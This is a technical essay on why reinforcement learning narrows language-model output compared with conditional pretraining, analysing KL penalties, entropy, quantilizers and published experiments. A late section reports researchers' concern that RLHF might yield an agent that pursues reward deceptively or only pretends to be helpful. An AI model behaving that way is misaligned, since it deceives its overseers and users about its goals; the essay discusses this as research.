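Sinha and colleagues say that the collapse is inevitable and doesn't depend on the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or the optimisation algorithm. They add that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains the expected reward. The three-output example supports these claims only in part.

Under plain gradient flow, the ratio of A to B grows without limit, but more slowly than the exponential rate the paper claims. The claim is based on the log-ratio rising linearly once one output is ahead, which would need a steady difference between the two update rates. In the example, this difference shrinks towards zero because A and B lose their advantage as C disappears. Late in training, the share of bad outputs falls roughly as 1/(2t), and the ratio grows only as the square root of t. Reaching 99.9 per cent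 good outputs takes about nine times as much training as reaching 99 per cent, and the ratio only triples.

The paper also says that the initial values of pᵢaᵢ determine which output wins. This isn't true when the rewards differ. Suppose A's reward were 0.9 and B's were 1. A could lead for a long time, but once C had disappeared, the average reward would lie between 0.9 and 1. A would then have a negative advantage and B a positive one, so B would eventually overtake A.

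Whether equally good outputs collapse also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's distribution, not its logits. This removes the factor pᵢ, so the log-ratio changes at the rate aᵢ − aⱼ, the difference in reward. Equally good outputs therefore keep their relative probabilities. A and B have equal rewards, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1 however long training lasts. The paper's abstract describes the log-ratio as evolving linearly in the reward difference, which is true of natural policy gradient but not of the paper's own theorem.

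A KL penalty also changes where training ends. It lowers A's net reward as A's probability rises above its value in the base model. When A is 24 times as likely as B, B's net reward exceeds A's by β ln(24/3), or 2.1β. The probabilities stop changing only when all net rewards are equal, which means that A is again three times as likely as B. Sinha and colleagues have better support for their claim that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. At the 24 to 1 ratio, the difference in net reward is 0.21 with β = 0.1 but 0.002 with β = 0.001. A run may well end before so small a difference has much effect.

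Developers can even include a penalty in their code that does not constrain the model. Shah and colleagues examined a common estimate of the KL divergence, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each sampled token. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the run should behave as if β were zero. In their mathematics experiments, adding it to the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, usually puts a different estimate in the loss. For a single token, that estimate gives the gradient of the forward KL penalty instead of the reverse KL penalty in the stated objective.

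*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a more pessimistic theorem. It groups solutions into strategies according to whether the same updates strengthen or weaken them, and shows that a fixed divergence penalty can't always stop one strategy from taking over. But the proof requires the best strategy's reward to exceed the second-best's by a large enough multiple of β, so the theorem doesn't cover A and B, whose rewards are equal.

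In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also improved and then fell abruptly under five training recipes, two of which included divergence penalties. The growth of A at B's expense can't explain this drop on its own, since a model that writes only A is always right. Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs several strategies to solve a varied set of problems, so losing them eventually lowers accuracy too.

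### Rewarding rare outputs more

Sinha and colleagues propose to divide each output's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. This cancels the advantage of being common. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards:

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ

In the three-output example, A and B would each reach 0.50, so the method doesn't restore the conditional distribution's ratio of 3 to 1. Like MARA, it is designed to even out probabilities rather than keep the base model's proportions.

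With graded rewards, the method also keeps some bad outputs. In the earlier example with five continuations, the offensive continuation, E, has a reward of 0.10 out of a total of 3.86, so the model would write it 2.6 per cent of the time. A real prompt has far more bad continuations than good ones, and even tiny rewards for the bad ones could add up to a large share of the total, so the method is safest when failures earn exactly zero.

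In practice, the researchers estimate each output's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. If ten samples contain A three times, B once and C six times, each A gets a reward of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and B gets 10. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps the rewards of very rare outputs from becoming too large.

Their main test with a language model used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers each. Each puzzle's full list of answers is known, so they could measure what fraction a trained model found. They trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct with ordinary GRPO, with FlowRL, and with GRPO plus inverse probability scaling.

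| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 11% | 61% |

FlowRL also trains the model to match the distribution of rewards instead of maximising their average. It still found fewer answers than GRPO on two of the puzzles and only slightly more on Boolean expressions, so a broad training target evidently doesn't guarantee diverse output.

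The gains from scaling are large, but the paper gives no figures for the model before training, so it is unclear whether scaling preserved variety that GRPO destroyed or taught the model to find answers it had rarely given. The result for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor. The others ranged from 18 to 42 per cent, and with groups of four the method barely beat ordinary GRPO.

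A smaller experiment tested the mechanism more directly on a grid where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward for both. GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. With scaling, it continued to reach both at similar rates. In molecular design, where the aim is to find many different candidates, scaling raised the number of molecules above a strict reward threshold from 418 to 1,580 on one task.

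All these tasks have a clear rule for when two outputs count as the same. Estimating how often a model has already told a given story would require judging whether two stories count as the same, which is much less certain. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that their frequency estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

### When the model cannot match its target

A model can also end up too narrow because it cannot represent its target distribution. Training can then only approximate the target, and the direction of the KL divergence determines the kind of approximation. Forward KL averages ln(target/model) over samples from the target, and reverse KL averages ln(model/target) over samples from the model.

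Suppose the target is to write "Time flows like a river" half the time and "Time steals like a thief" the other half. A limited model chooses the verb and the noun independently, so it can't write both sentences without sometimes writing "Time flows like a thief". Forward KL is infinite if the model never writes one of the target's sentences. Minimizing it gives each verb and each noun even odds, which makes half the output wrong. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever writes a sentence that the target excludes, so minimizing it produces a model that writes only one of the two sentences. Each solution is exactly one bit from the target, measured by the divergence it minimizes.

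Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost diversity of reasoning models to reverse KL, the divergence from the target that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises. As the penalty's weight β falls, the reward's part of the gradient grows as 1/β and comes to dominate. Training then increasingly resembles plain reward maximisation, even though a target based on pass-or-fail rewards stays as varied as the base model allows. They propose training instead with divergences between reverse and forward KL.

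The model's limits probably matter less for language models than the two sentences suggest. A language model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, so it could represent both sentences exactly, and both divergences are zero when the match is exact. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) describes the contrast specifically for models with little expressive capability, and *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) says that highly expressive models may reduce it. In the three-output example, the model loses B even though it can represent every possible distribution.

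Conditional training, like pretraining, reduces forward KL. If the model falls short of the target distribution, it should therefore tend to include some text from outside the target rather than omit text that belongs in it.

### What finite samples miss

The equations for A and B describe average updates, but each actual update depends on which outputs the model happens to write. Eight samples from the base model contain no B 43 per cent of the time. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the distribution that the next samples come from, so these omissions need not average out as they would if the distribution stayed fixed.

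Chance alone can remove a good output. Suppose a model has two good outputs, A and B, and initially writes A 75 per cent of the time. In each round of an idealised procedure, it writes n good outputs and then adopts their exact proportions. This doesn't favour A or B, because A's expected share in the next round equals its current share, but the actual share varies by chance. If a round contains only one of the two, the model never writes the other again. Every run eventually reaches this point, with A remaining in 75 per cent of runs and B in 25 per cent. The expected chance that two good outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, so it halves in about 11 rounds when n is 16 and in about 44 when n is 64.

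Language models take smaller steps and learn from many prompts at once, so they should drift more slowly. Still, some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number that the base model wrote less often, a result that chance can explain but the average update cannot.

Supervised training on a fixed collection can also miss rare outputs, but it doesn't compound the error in the same way. If developers filter a set of base model samples once and train on what is left, training doesn't directly reinforce a good text that happened to be missing. The omission doesn't make the next batch of training data narrower, though it would if they repeatedly trained the model on its own filtered outputs.

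### Entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate the loss of variety to gains in performance. In runs without any measure to preserve it, entropy fell sharply early in training, and performance R followed the model's entropy H according to

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants. At zero entropy R reaches its ceiling, b − a. The improvement still available at entropy H is a(e^H − 1), which is 0.65a at an entropy of 0.5 and only 0.11a at 0.1. By this formula, a model that has used up its entropy has nothing left to gain from more training.

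Cui and colleagues link the change in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. Entropy falls when training strengthens tokens that are already likely, and rises when it strengthens rare ones. In the three-output example, the bad output C is the most likely at first, so entropy rises from 1.30 bits to 1.39 by the time half the outputs are good. It then falls to 0.92 bits when 90 per cent are good and 0.32 when 99 per cent are. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance was positive for most of training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage.

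Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this loss of entropy by limiting updates on tokens with high covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, one of their methods kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did after GRPO's entropy had levelled off. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

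But higher entropy doesn't reliably mean better reasoning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that accuracy did not follow entropy across several methods. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71 per cent of the problems in MATH500. With another method, which Cui and colleagues had designed to preserve entropy, accuracy fell from 61 per cent to almost zero within 400 steps. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared KL penalties and got better results with reverse KL than with forward KL, which it suggests keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

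These findings count against using entropy to rank different methods, but they don't refute the formula, in which performance is highest at zero entropy. Neither result directly measures the variety of finished answers. Pass@64 comes somewhat closer. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best single answers on MATH500 had a pass@64 of 92.6 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent for a model whose single answers were less accurate.

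### Whether reinforcement learning stays close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), by contrast, argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model, even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only correct answers. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

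Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task, and a simple function of that divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation among the language models. To find the cause, the researchers also tested reinforcement learning with only correct samples. It behaved much like GRPO, so the benefit came from training on the model's own outputs, not from penalising bad ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar benefit when supervised fine-tuning uses fresh samples from the model at every epoch.

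Shenfeld and colleagues also give a proof that policy gradient converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, assuming that each update refits the model exactly to its own correct samples or that the refitting errors have a finite sum. With pass-or-fail rewards, that solution is the conditional distribution, so A and B should stay at 3 to 1. Gradient flow in the three-output example instead moves toward producing only A, because it doesn't meet either assumption. A single exact refit would give A 0.75 and B 0.25, but small gradient steps leave most of the refit undone, and the error shrinks only as 1/t, so the errors have no finite sum.

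Their general point still holds approximately in the example. The conditional distribution has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the base model, compared with 1.20 for a model that writes only A and 2.30 for one that supervised fine-tuning on examples of B alone would produce. Reinforcement learning therefore stays fairly close to the base model even when it loses B entirely. Keeping KL divergence small does little to protect diversity, because dropping a good but uncommon output increases the divergence only slightly.

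Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether a model kept its other abilities, not whether it kept a variety of answers to the prompts it trained on, which helps to reconcile their paper with the evidence of collapse. Their supervised data were also narrow. For mathematics, they used one correct solution per problem from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison favours reinforcement learning in much the same way as Olmo 3's, where direct reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity.

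A toy experiment tested a broader supervised target. A small network was given an image of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so every image had five correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on one or two of those answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another version, the labels were drawn from the distribution over correct answers closest to the base model, which keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the five correct digits. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

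## Conditional training and the distribution it learns

In the digit experiment, the researchers knew all five correct answers and could draw labels from them in the right proportions. Nobody has such a list of acceptable texts, so conditional training assumes that the pretraining data already contain acceptable text in natural proportions and uses a scorer to mark it.

### The procedure

Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained the model on each document as a sequence of labelled segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in Python code. For a document with n segments, the ordinary pretraining loss becomes

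loss = −log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here π is the model's probability, xᵢ is the text of segment i, and cᵢ is the control token in front of it, either "good" or "bad". The loss sums terms for the control tokens and terms for the text after them, so the model learns how likely a good or bad segment is at each point in a document and what each kind looks like.

For personal information and Python style, the threshold was zero violations, so one detected phone number made a sentence "bad". For toxicity, the threshold was an estimated toxicity probability of about 0.0006. One author wrote in a comment under the post that only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences received the "good" token. This figure probably applies to toxicity alone, since segments in the other two tasks only had to be free of violations. The figure means that most of the "bad" sentences were harmless.

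Earlier researchers had usually put control tokens in front of whole documents, but Korbak, Shi and colleagues found that labelling each segment worked substantially better. They also left a random 1 per cent of sentences without a token, which made the model slightly better at predicting text from GPT-3, their measure of general ability. When they used the method to fine-tune an existing model, both control tokens were new to it, and its performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of training.

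"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training with other ways to use the same scores. Filtering discards every document whose average reward is below a threshold and trains on the rest. Unlikelihood training trains on good segments as usual and lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones. Reward-weighted regression trains on all segments but weights each one's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward and β is a hyperparameter.

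Filtering also targets a conditional distribution, with the condition applied to whole documents, so the argument for diversity applies to it too. But the model learns nothing from the discarded text, which is a disadvantage. In these experiments, the model made about four passes over the best quarter of the documents. Reward-weighted regression targets the same tilted distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty, but approaches it by imitation. For toxicity, β was 1 and rewards lay between −1 and 0, so even the most toxic sentence had 37 per cent of the weight of a harmless one.

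### Related methods

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a language model released in 2019, on documents that began with codes for properties such as their source or genre. Users could then choose a code to control what the model generated.

Reinforcement learning researchers have used the same idea to learn good behaviour from a fixed set of recorded attempts, many of them poor. In Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019), the agent takes a desired reward as input and learns which actions led to rewards of that size. The decision transformer of Chen and colleagues (2021) is a sequence model that learns from records of rewards, states and actions. To get good behaviour from it, the user enters a high target reward and samples the next action.

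A numerical reward gives finer control than two tokens, but it also changes the target distribution. In the toy example with five continuations, conditioning on a reward of exactly 0.99 leaves only C, whereas a "good" token with a threshold of 0.90 covers A, B, C and D. A user can also enter a higher reward than any in the training data. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) value being able to choose a moderate reward, but warn that a careless user could ask for far more than the model can do. The "good" token avoids this problem because the training data contain many examples of it.

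Later versions changed the labels or the amount of text that had them. Google's PaLM 2 used control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, Rallio (2023) replaced the two tokens with descriptive tags and a brief synopsis of each passage. Such tags narrow each condition, but users can get variety by changing the tags.

### Why the loss preserves coverage

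Users sample after the "good" token, so the relevant part of the loss is the part for good text. For a single segment, its average is

−Σ p(x | good) log₂ π(x | good),

where p is the distribution of the training text. The sum covers all good text in proportion to how often it occurs, and each term grows as the model makes that text less likely. If the model gives any good text a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

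In the toy example, a model that matches the conditional distribution has a loss of 1.82 bits. A model that wrote C 97 per cent of the time and A, B and D 1 per cent each would have a higher average reward, 0.99 instead of 0.93, but its loss would be 5.5 bits.

The reward doesn't appear in the formula and affects training only through the labels. The training text is also fixed in advance, so the model trains on each text as often as it appears in the data, however likely the model currently is to produce it. Outputs that the model produces often therefore don't get the extra updates they would get in reinforcement learning.

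However, this protection is weak for rare text. Suppose a text makes up 0.1 per cent of the good part. If the model writes it half as often as it should and spreads the difference over the rest, the loss rises by only 0.0003 bits. Even if the model writes it a thousand times less often than it should, the loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. Better predictions of common text might reduce a small model's loss by more than this, so the model could write many rare texts too seldom and still have a loss close to the minimum.

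### How much entropy remains

Suppose a fraction q of the base distribution is good and the scorer's labels are certain. Conditioning then makes every good text 1/q times as likely. The KL divergence of the conditional distribution from the base is the average logarithm of this factor, log(1/q). In the toy example, q is 0.9, so the factor is 1.11 and the divergence is 0.15 bits. If only 5 per cent of sentences are good, the factor is 20 and the divergence is 4.3 bits. When the labels are uncertain, 1/q is the upper limit on how many times as likely a text can become.

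The same limit applies to groups of texts. For example, if 2 per cent of a base model's stories have a certain plot and 5 per cent of its stories are good, at most 40 per cent of the good stories can have that plot. Conditioning can therefore make a rare plot dominant only if good stories are also rare. It can also remove a plot completely, if none of the stories that use it are good.

The base entropy splits into three parts:

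H(base) = H(label) + q · H(good) + (1 − q) · H(bad)

H(label) is the uncertainty about whether a text is good or bad, and the other two terms are the entropies within each group, weighted by the group's share. In the toy example, the label's entropy is 0.47 bits, and the good group has an entropy of 1.82 bits and a weight of 0.9. The bad group has zero entropy because it contains only E. The total is 0.47 + 1.63 + 0 = 2.10 bits.

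The equation allows the good part to be broad or narrow. The table shows three base models that write good and bad text equally often. Within each group, all texts are equally likely.

| Good texts | Bad texts | Base entropy (bits) | Entropy after conditioning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 32 | 32 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 6 | 0 |

In all three cases, good texts become twice as likely and the KL divergence is 1 bit, but conditioning raises the entropy by 4 bits in the first case and reduces it to zero in the last. The post's claim that conditioning on a preference necessarily lowers entropy is therefore wrong. Conditioning is guaranteed to lower entropy only on average over the good and bad parts. If a base model wrote the same insult half the time, removing that insult would make its output more varied.

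The factor 1/q still rules out some kinds of collapse. If no text has a base probability above one in a million and 5 per cent of text is good, no good text can have a probability above one in 50,000 after conditioning, so the entropy is at least 15.6 bits. In the last row of the table, conditioning leaves only one text, but the base model already wrote that text half the time.

### From single sentences to whole texts

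These limits apply to each labelled unit. If 5 per cent of sentences are good in every context, conditioning each of five consecutive sentences on the "good" label can make a text up to 20⁵ (3.2 million) times as likely. The real factor should be smaller if good sentences tend to follow other good sentences.

Conditioning each sentence separately also targets a different distribution from conditioning the whole text. Suppose a story has two equally common openings, both good. The next sentence is good 90 per cent of the time after the first opening, but only 10 per cent of the time after the second. Among two-sentence stories in which both sentences are good, 90 per cent have the first opening. A model that continues from a new "good" token before each sentence writes both openings equally often, because each token labels only the sentence that follows it. In this case, labelling each sentence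 produces more varied openings than labelling whole stories.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues sampled code differently from other text. For code, they blocked the "bad" token and let the model write the "good" token before each new line. For toxicity and personal information, they supplied one "good" token at the start and then blocked both tokens. A perfectly trained model would write the later sentences like the 1 per cent of its training text without tokens, which is ordinary webtext, so the "good" token would affect them only through the opening sentence. A real model may instead treat the token as a description of the whole text, so the formula for a single segment doesn't determine how diverse these longer samples should be.

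### The comparison with quantilizers

The post describes conditioning on a desired outcome as closely related to quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising a utility function. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the risk of maximising with a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

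The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the toy example, with the reward as the utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.9 picks from A, B, C and D in their base proportions. With q = 0.4, it picks B 62.5 per cent of the time and C 37.5 per cent, as conditional training would with a threshold of 0.95.

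Quantilizers limit harm that the utility function leaves out. They make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the average harm left out is also at most 1/q times as large. If one trading strategy in a million causes a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing one each time it chooses. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility for any given limit on this ratio.

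This guarantee applies to hidden costs and does not ensure varied output. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could still write the same text every time if the base model in the last row of the table wrote that text half the time. The comparison therefore supports the post's broader safety argument more than its claim about diversity.

Conditional training also lacks some of the properties behind the guarantee. A quantilizer samples from the same top fraction of actions in every situation, but conditional training uses a fixed threshold, so the fraction that passes depends on the prompt. The limit on how much more likely a continuation can become is loosest where the base model behaves worst. After an abusive prompt, for example, perhaps only one continuation in a thousand would pass, so a passing continuation could become a thousand times as likely.

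The trained model only approximates its target. If it put 1 per cent of its probability on text that should never follow "good", its loss would rise by just 0.015 bits. The model could make some of that text much more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model stays within the quantilizer's limit.

The guarantee from quantilizing also depends on assumptions about the hidden effects. *when to use quantilization* points out that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when these effects can only be harmful and the base distribution's average harm is limited. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

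### Turning conditioning into maximisation

The line between conditioning and maximising is less clear when labels are uncertain. Suppose that the rewards in the toy example are the probabilities that a reader would label each continuation "good". Raising these probabilities to a power γ gives

p_γ(x) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)^γ

With γ = 0 this is the base distribution, and with γ = 1 it is the target of conditional training. Higher powers give more weight to the continuations most likely to get the label.

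| γ | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.09 | about 0 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0004 | about 0 | 0.18 |

At γ = 1, E keeps a probability of about 1 per cent because one reader in ten would accept it. At γ = 100, the model writes C nearly every time. The distribution at each γ is the tilted distribution for the reward ln p(good | x) with β = 1/γ, so a weak KL penalty has the same optimum as conditioning with a high power.

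Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, puts this into practice without a separate classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(good | x) is proportional to p(x | good)/p(x), so

log p_γ(x) = γ log p(x | good) + (1 − γ) log p(x) + constant

The first probability can come from a conditionally trained model given a "good" token, and the second from a model of unlabelled text. Language models usually combine the two one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole texts.

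If every label is certain, the proportions among good texts should stay the same however high the guidance power, as they do under a weak KL penalty with a pass-or-fail reward. But guidance uses a trained model's probability estimates, which contain errors. If the estimated ratio p(x | good)/p(x) is 1 per cent too high for one text, a power of 100 makes that text 2.7 times too likely relative to the others. Strong guidance could therefore narrow a model's output even when its target distribution is diverse.

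### Whether RLHF is also conditioning

RLHF with a KL penalty and conditional training can have the same target, but this doesn't establish that an RLHF model behaves like a conditioned base model. Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that it does, which they consider plausible but uncertain. They worry that training might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, possibly deceptively. The hypothesis is stronger than Korbak's claim, which concerns only the optimum of RLHF.

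The KL penalty is the main reason to believe the hypothesis, because it makes the optimum a Bayesian update of the base model. Hubinger and colleagues describe training without a penalty as an infinite update, which treats the reward as absolute truth. They think stopping training early might work about as well as an explicit penalty. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty raised the score from the learned reward model but didn't improve true reward at the same KL distance from the base model.

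RLHF has to store its condition in the model's weights, whereas a prompt supplies it directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if the condition is complex, training might instead produce an agent that works out what earns reward, because such an agent is simpler. Or training might keep only the parts of the model that predict how a helpful agent pursues its goals. They suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, so that the model still has to predict text in general.

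Some researchers treat mode collapse as evidence that RLHF models differ from the conditional optimum, since a model at that optimum would not lose outputs that are as good as the ones it keeps. They attribute this to pretraining reducing forward KL divergence while RLHF reduces reverse KL divergence.

Hubinger and colleagues, unlike Korbak, Bowman and Perez, suggest that mode collapse might even make a model safer. A model that spreads its probability widely sometimes produces text that no human would write, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to predict humans. Conditional training, which also reduces forward KL, may have the same drawback.

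Even if RLHF is a form of conditioning, it can be hard to tell what the condition is. It is clear when the reward is 1 for a picture with a cat and 0 otherwise. But when human raters score pictures for beauty, the model might learn to show a more beautiful world, to match those raters' tastes or to imitate someone who wants their approval. A reward for helpfulness could lead a model to imitate a helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or helpful text in general. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, RLHF would then have the same target as conditional training on that property.

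The choice of condition also affects diversity. Helpful text in general has many authors and styles, while text from one helpful assistant may have a single recognisable voice. A model could match that assistant's conditional distribution perfectly and still produce narrow output.

In conditional training, the scorer and the threshold define "good" precisely, but the good segments may also share traits that the scorer doesn't measure. Sentences with very low toxicity scores, for example, might also be unusually similar in subject or style, and the model would learn that similarity along with the absence of insults.

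## How diverse the preferred subset of webtext is

A model that learned the conditional distribution perfectly would produce text only as varied as the text that satisfies the condition. The paper behind the 2023 post gives indirect evidence of how varied that text is, because it compares the variety of outputs from differently trained models, including outputs after the "good" token.

### The 2023 experiments

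*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes 124-million-parameter models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the best amount for its size. The text for the toxicity and personal information tasks came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection. The text for the task of following the Python style guide came from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

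The researchers had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt and averaged the scorer's ratings. The average estimated probability of toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Only filtering achieved a better average than conditional training, and only on code style. Using feedback from the start also worked better than adding it later. On personal information, the models ended with 0.0013 violations per character when conditional training ran throughout, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it began in the last tenth.

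Another language model then searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. Scores for bad output kept rising over ten rounds for every method, but on toxicity and personal information the conditionally trained models stayed far below the ordinary ones. Conditional training hardly reduced general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the ordinary models averaged 72.1 for both tasks, while the conditionally trained models averaged 71.4 for toxicity and 72.5 for personal information.

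To measure diversity, the researchers pooled 2,048 samples from each model and computed the unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the word frequencies. They also measured the share of distinct words in each sample to detect repetition within a text. The table covers toxicity and personal information, and compares five methods with ordinary pretraining. Advantage-weighted regression is a variant of reward-weighted regression that first subtracts the model's predicted reward.

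| Method | Reduction in bad output | Unigram entropy | Distinct words within a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Large | Lower | About the same |
| Filtering | Large | Somewhat lower | About the same |
| Unlikelihood training | Large for toxicity, slight for personal information | About the same | Slightly fewer |
| Reward-weighted regression | Slight | About the same | Slightly fewer |
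| Advantage-weighted regression | Slight | About the same | Slightly fewer |

The paper plots the differences in diversity but doesn't give the numbers. An appendix does the same for bigram entropy, distinct bigrams and Self-BLEU. Korbak, Shi and colleagues conclude that no method caused a significant collapse of entropy in absolute terms.

The two reward-weighted methods preserved diversity partly because they changed the model so little. For personal information, reward-weighted regression used β = 10, so a sentence with one violation every ten characters still received 99 per cent of the weight of a clean one. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity for a similar reason.

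Unlikelihood training on toxicity is harder to dismiss, since it greatly reduced toxic output while keeping roughly the same entropy as ordinary pretraining. However, the model was very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage. Lowering the probability of some words also spreads probability over all the others, which can raise unigram entropy without adding ideas.

All these measures count words or short runs of words, so they could miss a change in the variety of meanings. The samples were generated without a prompt, so they reflect the range of webtext that a model imitates, not the variety of its answers to one request. The paper also has no RLHF results for comparison.

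### Whether a strict threshold explains the fall

Conditioning on the safest 5 per cent of sentences gives a KL divergence of 4.3 bits per sentence from the original distribution. If all sentences were equally likely, it would also reduce entropy by 4.3 bits. One author reported the 5 per cent figure, probably for toxicity.

Keeping only the safest 5 per cent of sentences removes a small part of the entropy per sentence. A 20-word sentence with 5 bits per word has 100 bits, of which about 96 would remain, so this subset still contains an enormous number of different sentences. If they were a random selection, word frequencies would stay the same, and so would unigram entropy. The strictness of the threshold therefore can't explain the fall in unigram entropy by itself. Either the selection favoured some words over others, or the model learned the selection imperfectly.

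The threshold was also far stricter than avoiding abuse requires. The ordinary model's samples had an average toxicity of 0.0141, so at most 2.8 per cent of them could have scored 0.5 or more. If sentences in webtext are similar, a threshold of 0.5 would have labelled at least 97 per cent of them "good", and each such label would have carried about 0.04 bits of information. The actual threshold was 0.00056, about 900 times lower, so it mainly separated harmless sentences from each other.

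Filtering kept the best quarter of documents, a looser condition than the one used in conditional training, and its entropy fell less, which fits the idea that strictness matters. But the comparison is weak because filtering scores whole documents, while conditional training scores sentences.

Entropy also fell on personal information, where the threshold was zero violations. The detector flagged web addresses and the names of people, places and organisations, as well as phone numbers, card numbers and email addresses. Names are a large and varied part of any vocabulary, so a model that successfully avoids them should have lower unigram entropy. The fall is therefore partly a result of meeting the condition, not a sign that the model failed to learn it. Suppose that 5 per cent of words are names, spread evenly over 10,000 names, and that the remaining words have an entropy of 9 bits. The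 total is 9.5 bits, and removing the names cuts it to 9.

Another result suggests that the toxicity model didn't follow its threshold strictly. The researchers estimated each model's forward KL divergence from GPT-3 by measuring the probability that each model assigned to 4,096 texts generated by GPT-3. If GPT-3's sentences resemble webtext, about 95 per cent of those texts would open with a sentence that the scorer labels "bad". A model that had perfectly learned to write only "good" openings would give them a probability of zero, and its divergence would be infinite. Yet conditional training had the lowest divergence of the five methods on toxicity.

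A small model probably can't predict whether a harmless sentence will fall above or below 0.00056. It would then learn only an approximate version of the condition, which makes mild sentences more likely without excluding the rest. This would help explain why such a strict threshold didn't cause a collapse.

A direct test would measure diversity at several thresholds. Korbak, Shi and colleagues varied the threshold, but they reported its effect on the preference score and the divergence from GPT-3 rather than on diversity. They also chose their final settings by those two measures, so a looser threshold might have kept more variety with a small increase in toxicity.

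### Labels compared with reinforcement learning

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method that also uses reward labels, offers a closer comparison with RLHF. It fine-tunes GPT-2 models in repeated rounds. In each round, the model generates new texts after a token for the highest reward. A scorer rates them, and the program sorts all the texts collected so far into five equal groups by reward, each with its own token. The model then trains on all five groups with the ordinary language-modelling objective and a KL penalty. After training, the user supplies the token for the best group to generate text.

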